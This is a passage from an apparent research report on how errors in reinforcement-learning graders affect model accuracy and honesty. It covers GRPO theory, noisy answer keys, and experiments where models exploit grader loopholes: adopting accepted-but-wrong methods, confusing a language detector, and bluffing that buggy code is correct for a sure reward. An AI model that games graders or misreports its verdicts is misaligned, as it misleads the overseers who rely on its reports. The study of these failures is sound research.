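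No published experiment appears to have trained a language model's stated confidence on deliberately corrupted verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checking errors, and the effects it reports concern accuracy and the exploitation of flawed checkers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), for example, injects errors into the tests that score a model's code and measures how many problems the model solves.

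The closest evidence comes from a classifier in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026). When trained on clean labels, the classifier had an average confidence 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy. With 10, 20 and 40 percent of labels corrupted, its confidence was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below its accuracy. This fits the calculation, in which random errors pull high confidence down. But each noise level had only one run, and the corrupted labels also affected a later adjustment of the confidences, so training may explain only part of the shift. At 10 percent noise, the calibration error was about the same as with clean labels because it ignores whether confidence is too high or too low.

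Label errors can also cause problems when a developer uses a model's confidence to decide which questions it should answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets a confidence threshold from labeled examples to limit the rate of wrong answers. Flipping 10 percent of those labels cut the share of questions answered from 85 percent to under 9 percent, leaving the system too cautious to be of much use.

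If the errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can undo their effect on the stated confidence, as with the tornado forecasts. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes a similar correction for classifiers by adjusting the measured accuracy within each band of confidence. The developer needs to know the average error rate in each band, but not which labels are wrong. Correcting the confidence wouldn't fix the bridge example, where the model has switched to a worse answer.

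### Fitting human scores with a proper rule

Many tasks have no simple answer key, so a person or a language model has to score written text. Such scores needn't be proper, so a writer may gain by guessing or by adding invented comments. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) search for the proper scoring rule closest to a set of human scores. They study courses in which students review each other's homework, and treat the instructor's review of the same homework as the truth.

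A language model first condenses the instructor's reviews of an assignment into a list of points, such as "part B is correct". It then classifies each review as agreeing, disagreeing or taking no position on each point. The payment for a point depends only on the student's position and the instructor's, so there are six payments to choose. Lu and colleagues choose the payments that bring the total closest to the instructor's scores, by mean squared error, under two conditions:

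- A student who knows the truth about a point must do at least as well by stating it as by any other report.
- A student who knows only how often the point is true must do at least as well by taking no position.

The conditions are linear in the payments, so the problem is convex and standard methods can solve it.

Suppose part B is correct in 70 percent of submissions. An instructor might naturally give 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for none. A student who hasn't read part B would then expect 0.7 by calling it correct and 0.5 by staying silent, so honesty has a margin of −0.2. One proper alternative is:

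| Student's position | Payment if part B is correct | Payment if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 0.71 | 0 |
| "Incorrect" | 0.29 | 1 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read part B now expects 0.5 from all three positions. Lying no longer earns this student more than honesty, but the margin for honesty is zero because the conditions require only a tie. A designer could require a minimum margin, as in the linear program for plumber reviews, and the problem would still be convex. For example, a reward of 0.6 for silence would give this student a margin of 0.1, but it would cut the margin for a student who knows that part B is correct from 0.21 to 0.11.

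Lu and colleagues tested their method on 516 peer reviews from two algorithms classes. The fitted rule's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's, compared with 0.29 for an earlier proper rule with fixed payments. The match could be weaker on new reviews, because the method fits six payments for each point and had only about 23 reviews per assignment. The experiments measured agreement with existing scores. They didn't test whether the rule made anyone more honest or use it to train a model.

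A confident tone doesn't raise a student's score under this rule unless it changes how the language model classifies the review. Misclassification doesn't make lying score better than honesty as long as the language model gets the student's position wrong less than half the time, however the review is worded. But it does shrink the margins. If the language model swaps "correct" and "incorrect" in 10 percent of reviews, the margins for students who know the truth fall by a fifth. The guarantee also assumes that the language model classifies the instructor's reviews perfectly, so it doesn't cover the kind of error that shifted RLCR's best confidence.

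Lu and colleagues also define a weaker standard. A scoring rule is ε-approximately proper if no misreport, under any belief, raises the expected score by more than ε, which means the honesty margin is never below −ε. For a fixed answer, RLCR's reward under the random errors in the first example is 0.04-approximately proper. A model that is certain its answer is right gains the most from misreporting, by stating 0.8 instead of 1. As in the forecasting contests, the most profitable misreport can be far from the true belief even when the gain is small.

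## Graders with random errors and graders with patterned errors

The experiments below measure whether a model's answers are correct, not whether they are honest. The results are still relevant to honesty margins because training responds to differences in reward, whatever the developer meant to encourage. When both verdicts earn the same reward for being right, random errors multiply the honesty margin by J, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers. If a grader's errors reduce J to zero, honest verdicts lose their advantage too. Correctness is also much easier to check than honesty, so researchers can add errors of a known size and kind to a grader and measure their effect on training.

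### The gap between right and wrong answers

*Rate or Fate?*, the work that injects errors into the tests of a model's code, also derives how GRPO responds to such a grader. Suppose the grader accepts wrong answers with probability e₀ and rejects right ones with probability e₁, at random, and a share w of the model's answers to a question are wrong. The grader then accepts a share

q = (1 − w)(1 − e₁) + we₀ = 1 − e₁ − Jw

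of all the answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which is about σ = √(q(1 − q)) in a large group. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training promotes or discourages it. Right answers have an average advantage of (1 − e₁ − q)/σ = Jw/σ, and wrong ones have (e₀ − q)/σ = −J(1 − w)/σ. The gap between them is J/σ.

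In the simplest version of the theory, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η(J/σ)w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate. One factor of w(1 − w) appears because the comparison needs both right and wrong answers, and the other because a probability near 0 or 1 moves little when the model's parameters change. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is above 0 and take over if J is below 0. At J = 0 neither kind gains on average. *Rate or Fate?* therefore predicts that random errors slow learning without changing where it ends, as long as J stays positive.

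Dividing by σ cancels a change in the scale of the rewards, but it doesn't make up for a small J, because random errors lower J while keeping the rewards spread out. On a question the model gets right half the time, error rates of 25 percent in each direction cut J from 1 to 0.5 but leave σ at 0.5, so J/σ falls from 2 to 1 and learning takes about twice as long.

The accompanying experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with five runs per setting and no KL penalty. The model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems before training. The table adds the starting gap J/σ, calculated as if the model had that accuracy on every problem.

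| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Starting gap | Solved after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicts the direction well. At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The paper's formulas for late training predict the opposite, that wrong answers should fade faster when there are no false negatives, although the paper presents the result as support for them. The starting gap explains the result better, because when most answers are wrong, false positives affect most of the group and raise σ.

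The gap doesn't explain everything, since the second and third rows start out almost equal but end 2.6 points apart. One likely reason is that a grader rejecting 70 percent of right answers accepts almost nothing from a weak model. At 12.8 percent accuracy, about 73 percent of groups of eight would contain no accepted answer, so GRPO would have nothing to compare. The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than expected from such a small negative gap. The paper's tentative explanation is that a failing model writes longer answers, some of which hit the length limit and score zero even if they were heading toward a right answer.

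These runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up. With a KL penalty they never would, because training settles where the reward's push balances the penalty's pull toward the reference model. Under the earlier formula for undivided rewards, training multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by e^(J/β). With β = 0.1, a model that starts out right 20 percent of the time would end up right almost always with a perfect grader, 83 percent of the time at J = 0.3, and 29 percent of the time at J = 0.05.

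### A small gap in a finite training run

A positive J can also be too small to matter in practice. If a grader accepts 52.5 percent of right answers and 47.5 percent of wrong ones, J is 0.05. If we estimate each rate from n answers, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about √(2 × 0.25/n). The true gap of 0.05 equals two standard errors when n is 800, which requires 800 right answers and 800 wrong ones. Halving J would quadruple both numbers.

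GRPO compares far fewer answers at a time. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, this grader accepts more right answers than wrong ones 42 percent of the time, more wrong than right 31 percent of the time, and equal numbers 27 percent of the time. The Python experiments sampled only 16 answers per problem over the whole run, so noise would hide anything the model had to learn separately for each problem. The model can learn a habit that helps on every problem, such as checking edge cases, from more than 160,000 answers. Saying what the model believes could be a habit of this kind, in which case a small J might still support it, but only if the errors don't favor some other habit.

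How errors are arranged within a group also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed every test result in a group. This reverses all the group's advantages, so reversing groups with probability f makes the average training signal 1 − 2f times the clean one. When 20 percent of groups were reversed, the validation score stayed within 1 point of clean training, although the confidence interval allows a loss of almost 3 points. At 30 percent, the loss was about 2 points.

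Errors did more harm when they hit individual programs or tests than when they hit whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10 percent of results, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.891 for reversals of whole groups, 0.864 for whole programs, and 0.854 for single tests. Groups in which every answer is wrong help explain the difference. Reversing all eight verdicts in such a group makes every reward 1 instead of 0, and GRPO still learns nothing because the rewards are all equal. Reversing one verdict makes a wrong answer the group's only success, with an advantage of about 2.6. If 10 percent of verdicts were reversed individually, 57 percent of groups of eight would contain at least one reversal.

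Results also vary from model to model in ways that J can't explain. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for a share of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5 to 72 percent on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, with rewards flipped for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 76 percent when none were flipped. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

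### Wrong answers in the answer key

Some earlier experiments seemed to show that a model could learn mathematics even from an answer key that was entirely wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined one such key, which consisted of a model's own supposedly wrong answers. Eight of the first 20 answers they checked were right. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list the acceptable answers to each problem, compared the key with those lists, checked samples by hand, and removed 16.4 percent of the data. Some right answers had been marked wrong because the problem had several valid answers, and others because the checking software had missed that two expressions were equal.

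After this cleaning, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the wrong answer key left it 8.5 to 10 points less accurate than training on a clean one. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 at 100 percent.

Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes that people had made. They checked 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the errors they found in 372 of them. Five models, ranging from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

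Wrong answer keys may do more lasting harm than random flips, even when they reduce J less. Suppose that on every question a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, and other wrong answers otherwise. If the key lists that particular wrong answer, the grader rejects every right answer and accepts 57 percent of the wrong ones, so J for that question is −0.57. If 30 percent of keys are wrong in this way, the overall J is 0.53, whereas randomly flipping 30 percent of verdicts gives a J of 0.4. But the wrong keys reward whatever flawed reasoning leads the model to its most common mistake, and the model can carry that reasoning over to other questions, while random flips don't favor any particular mistake.

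The training records fit this explanation. Zhu and Kang's model earned an average reward 149 percent higher on the wrong key than on the clean one, because the wrong key already matched the model's mistakes. The model's answers also became less varied.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a similar kind of error. They replaced correct labels with each model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of labels wrong, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got noticeably worse once 50 percent of labels were wrong. The disagreement with Zhu and Kang is partly over what counts as tolerance. Rahman and colleagues emphasize that a model still improves, whereas Zhu and Kang measure how far it falls short of training on correct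 labels.

The difference between Qwen and Llama seems to come partly from earlier training. In mathematics, Llama fitted wrong labels nearly as fast as right ones, and its written reasoning often failed to support its answers. Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning. After both steps, it improved even when 70 percent of the labels were wrong. If earlier training can determine whether a model improves despite wrong labels, no single tolerable error rate will apply to every model.

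Gupta and Joshi's survey explains most of the conflicting results by separating kinds of error. The studies that found imperfect graders good enough mostly used random flips, while Zhu and Kang used labels that followed the model's own mistakes. Differences in training setup explain some of the remaining conflict. One group reported losses of up to 30.7 points from random flips, but it trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without clipping, the usual limit on how far a single update can move the model. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, especially whether the model can learn to produce the answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

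### Errors that the model can learn to produce

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums of long decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly, and added either random or patterned errors to the checker. The training method was a close relative of GRPO. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6 percent of the sums right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2 percent. The table shows their accuracy after training.

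| Error in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a harmless turn of phrase | 64.3% | 54.3% |
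| Accepts any answer with a feature of an unsuitable method | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Patterned false negatives did little harm because the models could avoid them. Even when the grader rejected every answer in English, both models eventually learned the task. Qwen switched languages, and OLMo found a way to confuse the language detector. Patterned false positives did much more harm. A grader that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so the models had little left to learn from.

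The last row of the table contradicts a simple reading of the J theory. The grader in that row never rejected a right answer, so J could not fall below zero, yet accuracy collapsed. Suppose a model uses its ordinary method 95 percent of the time and gets 20 percent of those answers right. The other 5 percent of the time, it uses an unsuitable method whose answers are always wrong but always accepted. The grader accepts all the right answers and only 6 percent of the wrong ones, so J = 0.94. But the ordinary method gets an average reward of 0.2 and the unsuitable one gets 1, so training favors the unsuitable method.

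The theory assumes that training can directly promote right answers. In this example, the model must choose a method before it knows whether the answer will be right, and the unsuitable method earns five times as much reward. J compares right answers with the average wrong answer, whereas an honesty margin compares the honest report with the best misreport. Here the ordinary method's margin over the unsuitable one is −0.8, even though the grader's J is excellent. As the model adopts the unsuitable method, the grader passes nearly all of its wrong answers and J falls toward zero.

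To find out which features are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues ran about 60 more training runs with OLMo, each with a grader that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Two things mattered: how often the model used the phrase before training, and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. They measured the second by the average advantage that a perfect grader would give those answers. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

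| Advantage under a perfect grader | Frequency before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |

A common phrase associated with bad answers led to collapse. A rarer one with about the same disadvantage did almost no harm, because the model learned to answer correctly before the phrase could spread. Phrases associated with good answers spread even when they were rare, and they held the score down because wrong answers containing them passed. Gupta and Joshi summarize the damage as the product of the two factors, but the examples don't follow that rule. The phrase with the largest product, in the first row, lowered the score by about 20 points, while a phrase with a product half that size and the opposite sign destroyed the model's performance.

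We can judge from the perfect grader's verdict whether spreading the feature would do damage, but whether it spreads depends on how much reward it earns from the faulty grader compared with what the model can earn in other ways. When the grader accepted the unsuitable method only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than normal. This fits the example above, because a model earns more by ordinary work once it learns to answer correctly more than half the time. At an acceptance rate of 80 percent, one model started to collapse but later recovered. An instruction-tuned model that never produced the feature trained normally.

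A grader with a lower error rate can even produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. The grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. A two-sided range at least keeps the right answer in the middle, whereas a one-sided range rewards overestimating or underestimating, much like a judge that consistently favors confidence.

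Natural errors also differ in whether a model can exploit them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on new problems, and the false positives didn't spread over 800 steps. In another, 5 of 10 models trained against a language-model judge collapsed after learning to give answers that had little or no content but still passed.

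### Measuring the grader during training

A developer who measured the grader in the two-method example before training would find J = 0.94 and might reasonably use it. If the developer measured again on the trained model's outputs, J would be near zero. Both measurements are necessary because J depends on the model as well as the grader. The false positive rate is an average over the wrong answers that the particular model gives. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) likewise found that a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't necessarily show how well it resists exploitation in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without an answer key that caught 68 percent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent from strong ones.

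To measure J, the developer needs a trusted check of some of the model's answers. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers, the estimate of J is accurate to within about 0.1, which is enough to recognize a good grader but not to tell J = 0.05 from zero. The developer also needs separate estimates for different kinds of question and for common features of the answers.

Gupta and Joshi propose a protocol for reporting grader error. Researchers would report the false positive and false negative rates, or J with an interval, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They would describe how the errors are structured and search for answers that fool any language-model grader. They would also plot a trusted score beside the training reward, report the final model as well as the best one, and repeat the experiment with different random seeds and more than one model family. The trusted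 score is the most important of these for catching exploitation early, because the training reward can keep rising while accuracy falls.

### What noise corrections achieve

If the errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can replace the reward r with (r − e₀)/J, which averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Surrogate scoring rules for forecasts use the same principle. GRPO's normalization would cancel this correction, so published methods apply it after normalizing. Egashira and colleagues point out that one of these methods, by Cai and colleagues, in effect changes the learning rate. Such a correction can restore the average size of the training update, but it also magnifies the noise, so it doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to detect a small J.

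Cai and colleagues also developed a version that needs only the false negative rate. To estimate this rate during training, a small language model rechecks about 10 percent of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, this version raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the planted errors were rejections of certain answer formats. With real graders, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward. Another method, by El Mansouri and colleagues, estimates a reward model's error rates from labeled examples and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

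Neither method can identify which labels are wrong. In an experiment with half the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang gave the Cai correction the true noise rates, and it still did not consistently improve on plain GRPO. An average error rate can change the size of an update, but on a question with a wrong key the update goes in the wrong direction. Of the remedies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, only rechecking the labels worked for this problem.

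Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that a model can learn to produce. Egashira and colleagues instead tried replacing the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. When the faulty grader accepted near misses or a harmless phrase, using the perfect grader on every tenth step was mostly enough to keep the models improving, though more slowly. When it accepted the unsuitable method, the perfect grader was needed on every second step to prevent collapse. In most cases the models kept producing the feature that the faulty grader accepted, but learned to combine it with correct work.

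## Models rewarded for a claim that cannot be checked

Tests can show that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. Suppose a developer trains a model to review code. If the model answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a script can run the program on that input and confirm the failure. If the model answers "correct", the developer can only run the existing tests, so the model is also rewarded for calling a buggy program correct when the tests miss the bug. For such a program, the model is certain to be rewarded for answering "correct", but is rewarded for answering "buggy" only if it finds an input that triggers the bug.

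Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied the conditions under which reinforcement learning teaches a model to take the sure reward. They call it a bluff when the model falsely answers "correct", and an attempt when it answers "buggy" and gives an example of the bug. A bluff always earns a reward of b. An attempt earns r if a checker accepts the example and nothing otherwise. If the checker accepts a share p of the model's attempts, the average reward for an attempt is pr, so the honest verdict's margin over a bluff is pr − b.

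They measure honesty as the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy. In this report's terms, that share measures truthfulness. The evidence about what the models believe comes from a separate test of their internal activations.

### Three tasks with a sure reward

The first task uses short Python functions. Half are correct solutions, and half are copies with one small change that makes a hidden test fail. The checker accepts an example of a bug if the altered function crashes, stalls or gives a different result from the original. The verdict "correct" always receives a reward of 0.3. Bottman and Oblomkov chose not to check that verdict with the hidden tests, so every buggy program represents one whose bug the tests would miss.

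The second task uses logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules. The model must label a goal "derivable" if it follows from the facts and "underivable" if it doesn't. It can support "derivable" with a proof, and "underivable" with a complete list of everything that does follow. A valid proof receives a reward of 1, a valid list receives r, and "derivable" without a valid proof receives 0.6, even when the label is wrong.

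This loophole is artificial, because a program can check both verdicts. When models earned a reward only for valid proofs and lists, they stayed 90 to 99.5 percent honest. That remedy doesn't work for code, because if "correct" earned nothing, the model could earn a reward only by saying "buggy". The third task rewards the model for saying "I don't know" to a math problem.

### The comparison inside one group

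Suppose GRPO samples n answers about one buggy program, of which k are bluffs and the rest are attempts. The average reward is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting it from the expected reward for each kind of answer gives

bluff: ((n − k)/n)(b − pr), and attempt: (k/n)(pr − b).

With four bluffs and four attempts, b = 0.6 and pr = 0.48, the average reward is 0.54. Each bluff is 0.06 above average and each attempt is 0.06 below, so training makes bluffs more common. A different mix would change the sizes of these differences but not their signs. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predict, as a baseline, that honesty survives if pr/b is above 1, meaning the margin is positive.

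### The pull of the correct programs

The baseline does not account for the half of the training data made up of correct programs. Training the model to answer "correct" on these programs also makes it more likely to give that answer on buggy ones.

To include this effect, let h be the chance that the model says "buggy" about a given program. A group of n answers pushes the model toward "buggy" with an average strength of

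(n − 1)h(1 − h) × (expected reward for "buggy" − expected reward for "correct").

The factor h(1 − h) is ¼ when the model gives each verdict half the time and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same one, because few groups then contain both verdicts to compare. The difference in rewards is pr − b on a buggy program and −b on a correct one, since no example of a bug in a correct program can be valid.

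Each update also moves the verdict on other programs. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate how far from the model's gradients, using one average for each kind of pair. Adding up the pushes gives their full condition for a training step to make the model more honest:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = sW_o c/(W_t b).

- p̃ is the success rate of attempts, with more weight on buggy programs about which the model is still undecided.
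- W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs, and W_o is the same sum over the correct ones. Each measures how undecided the model still is about that kind of program.
- c is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on the correct programs. For code it equals b.
- s is how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. It is 0 if the two kinds don't affect each other and 1 if the model moves its verdict on all programs together.

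κ compares how strongly the correct programs pull the model toward "correct" with the influence of the buggy ones. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, one of the two code models, s was 0.89 before reinforcement learning and W_o/W_t was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. The weighted success rate was 0.67, lower than the plain rate of 0.735, and the condition requires pr/b to be above about 2.1.

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same figure. A reviewer who can't tell buggy programs from correct ones, and who sees equal numbers of both, expects a reward of ½pr for saying "buggy" and b for saying "correct". Saying "buggy" therefore has the higher expected reward only if pr/b is above 2. A model with s close to 1 at first faces similar incentives. As its verdicts on the correct programs settle, W_o and κ fall, and the threshold approaches the baseline of 1.

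### Where honesty survived

Bottman and Oblomkov measured p for seven starting models and then trained each with several payoffs. In the table, a puzzle's depth is the number of levels in its proofs. A sharpened model had already trained on a reward given only for valid proofs and lists, which raised its p. A run survived if the model ended at least 60 percent honest, and collapsed if it ended at most 20 percent honest. For the math task, honesty means answering instead of claiming ignorance.

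| Task and starting model | p | Every run collapsed at pr/b = | Every run survived at pr/b = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Puzzles, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Puzzles, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Puzzles, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | no collapse found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
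| Math with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, and the prediction used no constant fitted to the results. But the gaps between the columns are wide, so the code results would fit a threshold anywhere from 0.95 to 2. Eight of the thirteen ratios in the table have only one run each. All the models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and training lasted at most 200 steps.

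The margins that separated success from failure were also small. On the depth-2 puzzles, both runs with the checker ended at least 94 percent honest at a ratio of 1.07 (a margin of 0.04), while every run ended at zero percent honest at a ratio of 0.80 (a margin of −0.12). The KL penalty was only 0.001, so it did little to keep the models near their starting behavior.

The threshold also depends on the version of GRPO. Many versions subtract the group's average reward and then divide by the spread of the rewards, but Bottman and Oblomkov only subtracted the average. They calculate, but didn't test, that dividing would lower the depth-2 threshold to about r = b, or pr/b = 0.77. When r is just above b, a group whose attempts are all valid has nearly equal rewards, and dividing by their tiny spread turns a slight advantage for the attempts into a large update in their favor.

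### A race between better attempts and more bluffs

Runs slightly below the threshold can survive because p changes during training. The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at making them as long as it keeps trying. But the negative margin also makes it try less often.

At pr/b = 0.95 on the depth-2 puzzles, honesty fell to between 6 and 48 percent in four runs. All four recovered to between 68 and 85 percent after 160 steps. Their success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised pr/b to about 1.07 and made the margin positive.

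To test whether the improvement caused the recovery, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery. It gave an honest verdict a reward of r with probability equal to the starting model's p. The expected reward for an honest verdict was the same at the start, but the lottery rewarded valid and invalid attempts equally often, so its rewards did not distinguish between them (J = 0). All four lottery runs at 0.95 collapsed to 1 percent honest or less.

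In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with the checker survived, two ended in between and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed. Lottery runs above the threshold survived because the honest verdict already received a higher reward on average.

A model could also raise its success rate by attempting only easy puzzles. In the runs at 0.95, attempts late in training were valid about 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute about 11 of those points to better attempts and 1 to easier puzzles.

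Recovery is unreliable even slightly further below the threshold. At 0.93, one of two runs survived, although the two had looked alike for the first 30 steps. Before the runs on depth-3 puzzles at 0.92 finished, Bottman and Oblomkov used a simulation to estimate that each run with the checker had a 4 to 13 percent chance of surviving. None of the three runs with the checker survived, though they ended between 20 and 47 percent honest, while the lottery runs ended near zero.

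### Honesty can fall before it rises

A run just above the threshold has a positive margin, but the other kind of item can still make the model less honest at first. With the checker and ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, the depth-2 models fell from 99 percent honest to between 84 and 94 percent at their first evaluations, then recovered to between 94 and 98 percent.

The pull faded within 11 to 18 steps, as the models settled on "derivable" for the derivable puzzles. Honesty in the training samples didn't start to rise until steps 29 to 34, partly because the optimizer averages recent updates with earlier ones.

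The dip was much deeper on code. At pr/b = 1.25, a margin of 0.075, the share of buggy programs that Qwen called buggy fell from 66 percent to zero by step 30, then recovered to 39 percent by step 100. Phi's share fell from 65 to 7 percent and reached 49 percent at step 200. A developer who stopped at step 30 would have concluded that this reward trains models to bluff. Neither model had fully recovered by the end of the run, so we can't be sure that either would have with more training.

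Removing the correct programs from training removed the dip. At the same ratio, a Qwen model trained only on buggy programs called 92 percent of them buggy at step 10, compared with 26 percent when training included both kinds. However, with no correct programs in training to stop it from reporting bugs everywhere, the model also called every correct program buggy by step 30.

### When the honest verdict pays too much

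Raising r increases the margin for honesty on buggy programs, but it also pulls the model toward "buggy" on correct ones. Let s′ measure how far updates on buggy programs move the verdict on correct programs. Bottman and Oblomkov predict that the model starts calling correct programs buggy when

p̃r/b > 1 + W_o c/(s′W_t b).

For both code models, this ceiling works out to a pr/b of about 2.15 to 2.2. One run of each model on either side of it gave these results after 100 steps:

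| Model and payoff ratio | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen, 2 | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| Qwen, 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi, before training | 65% | 74% | 70% |
| Phi, 2 | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| Phi, 3 | 87% | 52% | 70% |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Their gains on buggy programs were no larger than their losses on correct ones.

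Suppose a model reviewing a program believes that it has a bug with probability u, and that if there is a bug, the model will find a working example with probability p. Its expected reward is upr for saying "buggy" and b for saying "correct", so "buggy" has the higher expected reward when u is above b/(pr). That cutoff is 80 percent when the ratio pr/b is 1.25, 50 percent when it is 2, and 33 percent when it is 3. At a ratio of 3, a model that sees a 40 percent chance of a bug does better by reporting one, even though it thinks the program is probably correct. Increasing the margin for an honest "buggy" has made the margin for an honest "correct" negative in this case.

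The puzzles showed little of this effect. A valid proof of "derivable" earns a reward of 1, compared with 0.6 for an unsupported claim, so derivable puzzles push the model more strongly toward the correct answer. Bottman and Oblomkov put the ceiling for depth 2 near 4. At the highest ratio they tried, 3, the model still answered 98 percent of derivable puzzles correctly.

### Paying generously first

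The race suggests a way to train at a payoff that would otherwise cause collapse. The developer first trains with the checker at a higher payoff, so that pr/b is well above 1 and the model's attempts improve. The developer then measures p again and lowers r/b once p is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 at the lower payoff.

At depth 2, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the payoff to a level that corresponded to a ratio of 0.95 for the starting model. Because the success rate had risen to 0.87, the ratio for the improved model was 1.06. The model stayed between 89 and 99 percent honest for another 100 steps. Bluffs reappeared in about 8 percent of its training samples on underivable puzzles, then became rarer again.

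When the generous phase used the lottery instead, the success rate stayed at 0.76. After the same cut, with the checker now in place, the model's honesty fell to 29 percent and then recovered to 83 percent. Its ratio at the cut was only 0.93, so waiting until the ratio passes 1 may be more cautious than necessary.

The schedule made a larger difference at depth 3. Sharpening served as the generous phase and raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. At a payoff that gave the original model a ratio of 0.92, the sharpened model had a ratio of 1.07. In three runs at that payoff, the sharpened model stayed at least 67 percent honest and ended between 78 and 82 percent. Models trained at that payoff from the start fell to between 4 and 15 percent honest and ended between 20 and 47 percent.

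The sharpened model also trained for 200 more steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the payoffs' order from that of extra training. The three runs also started from the same sharpened model. A temporary generous phase might be most useful on code, where too generous a reward for too long makes a model report bugs everywhere, but Bottman and Oblomkov tested the schedule only on puzzles.

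### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that calls every puzzle derivable might still be able to tell which ones are, or it might have lost that ability. To find out, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They fitted the probe to the depth-2 model before reinforcement learning, and it identified derivable puzzles with 99 percent accuracy. They then applied the unchanged probe to ten models that had collapsed.

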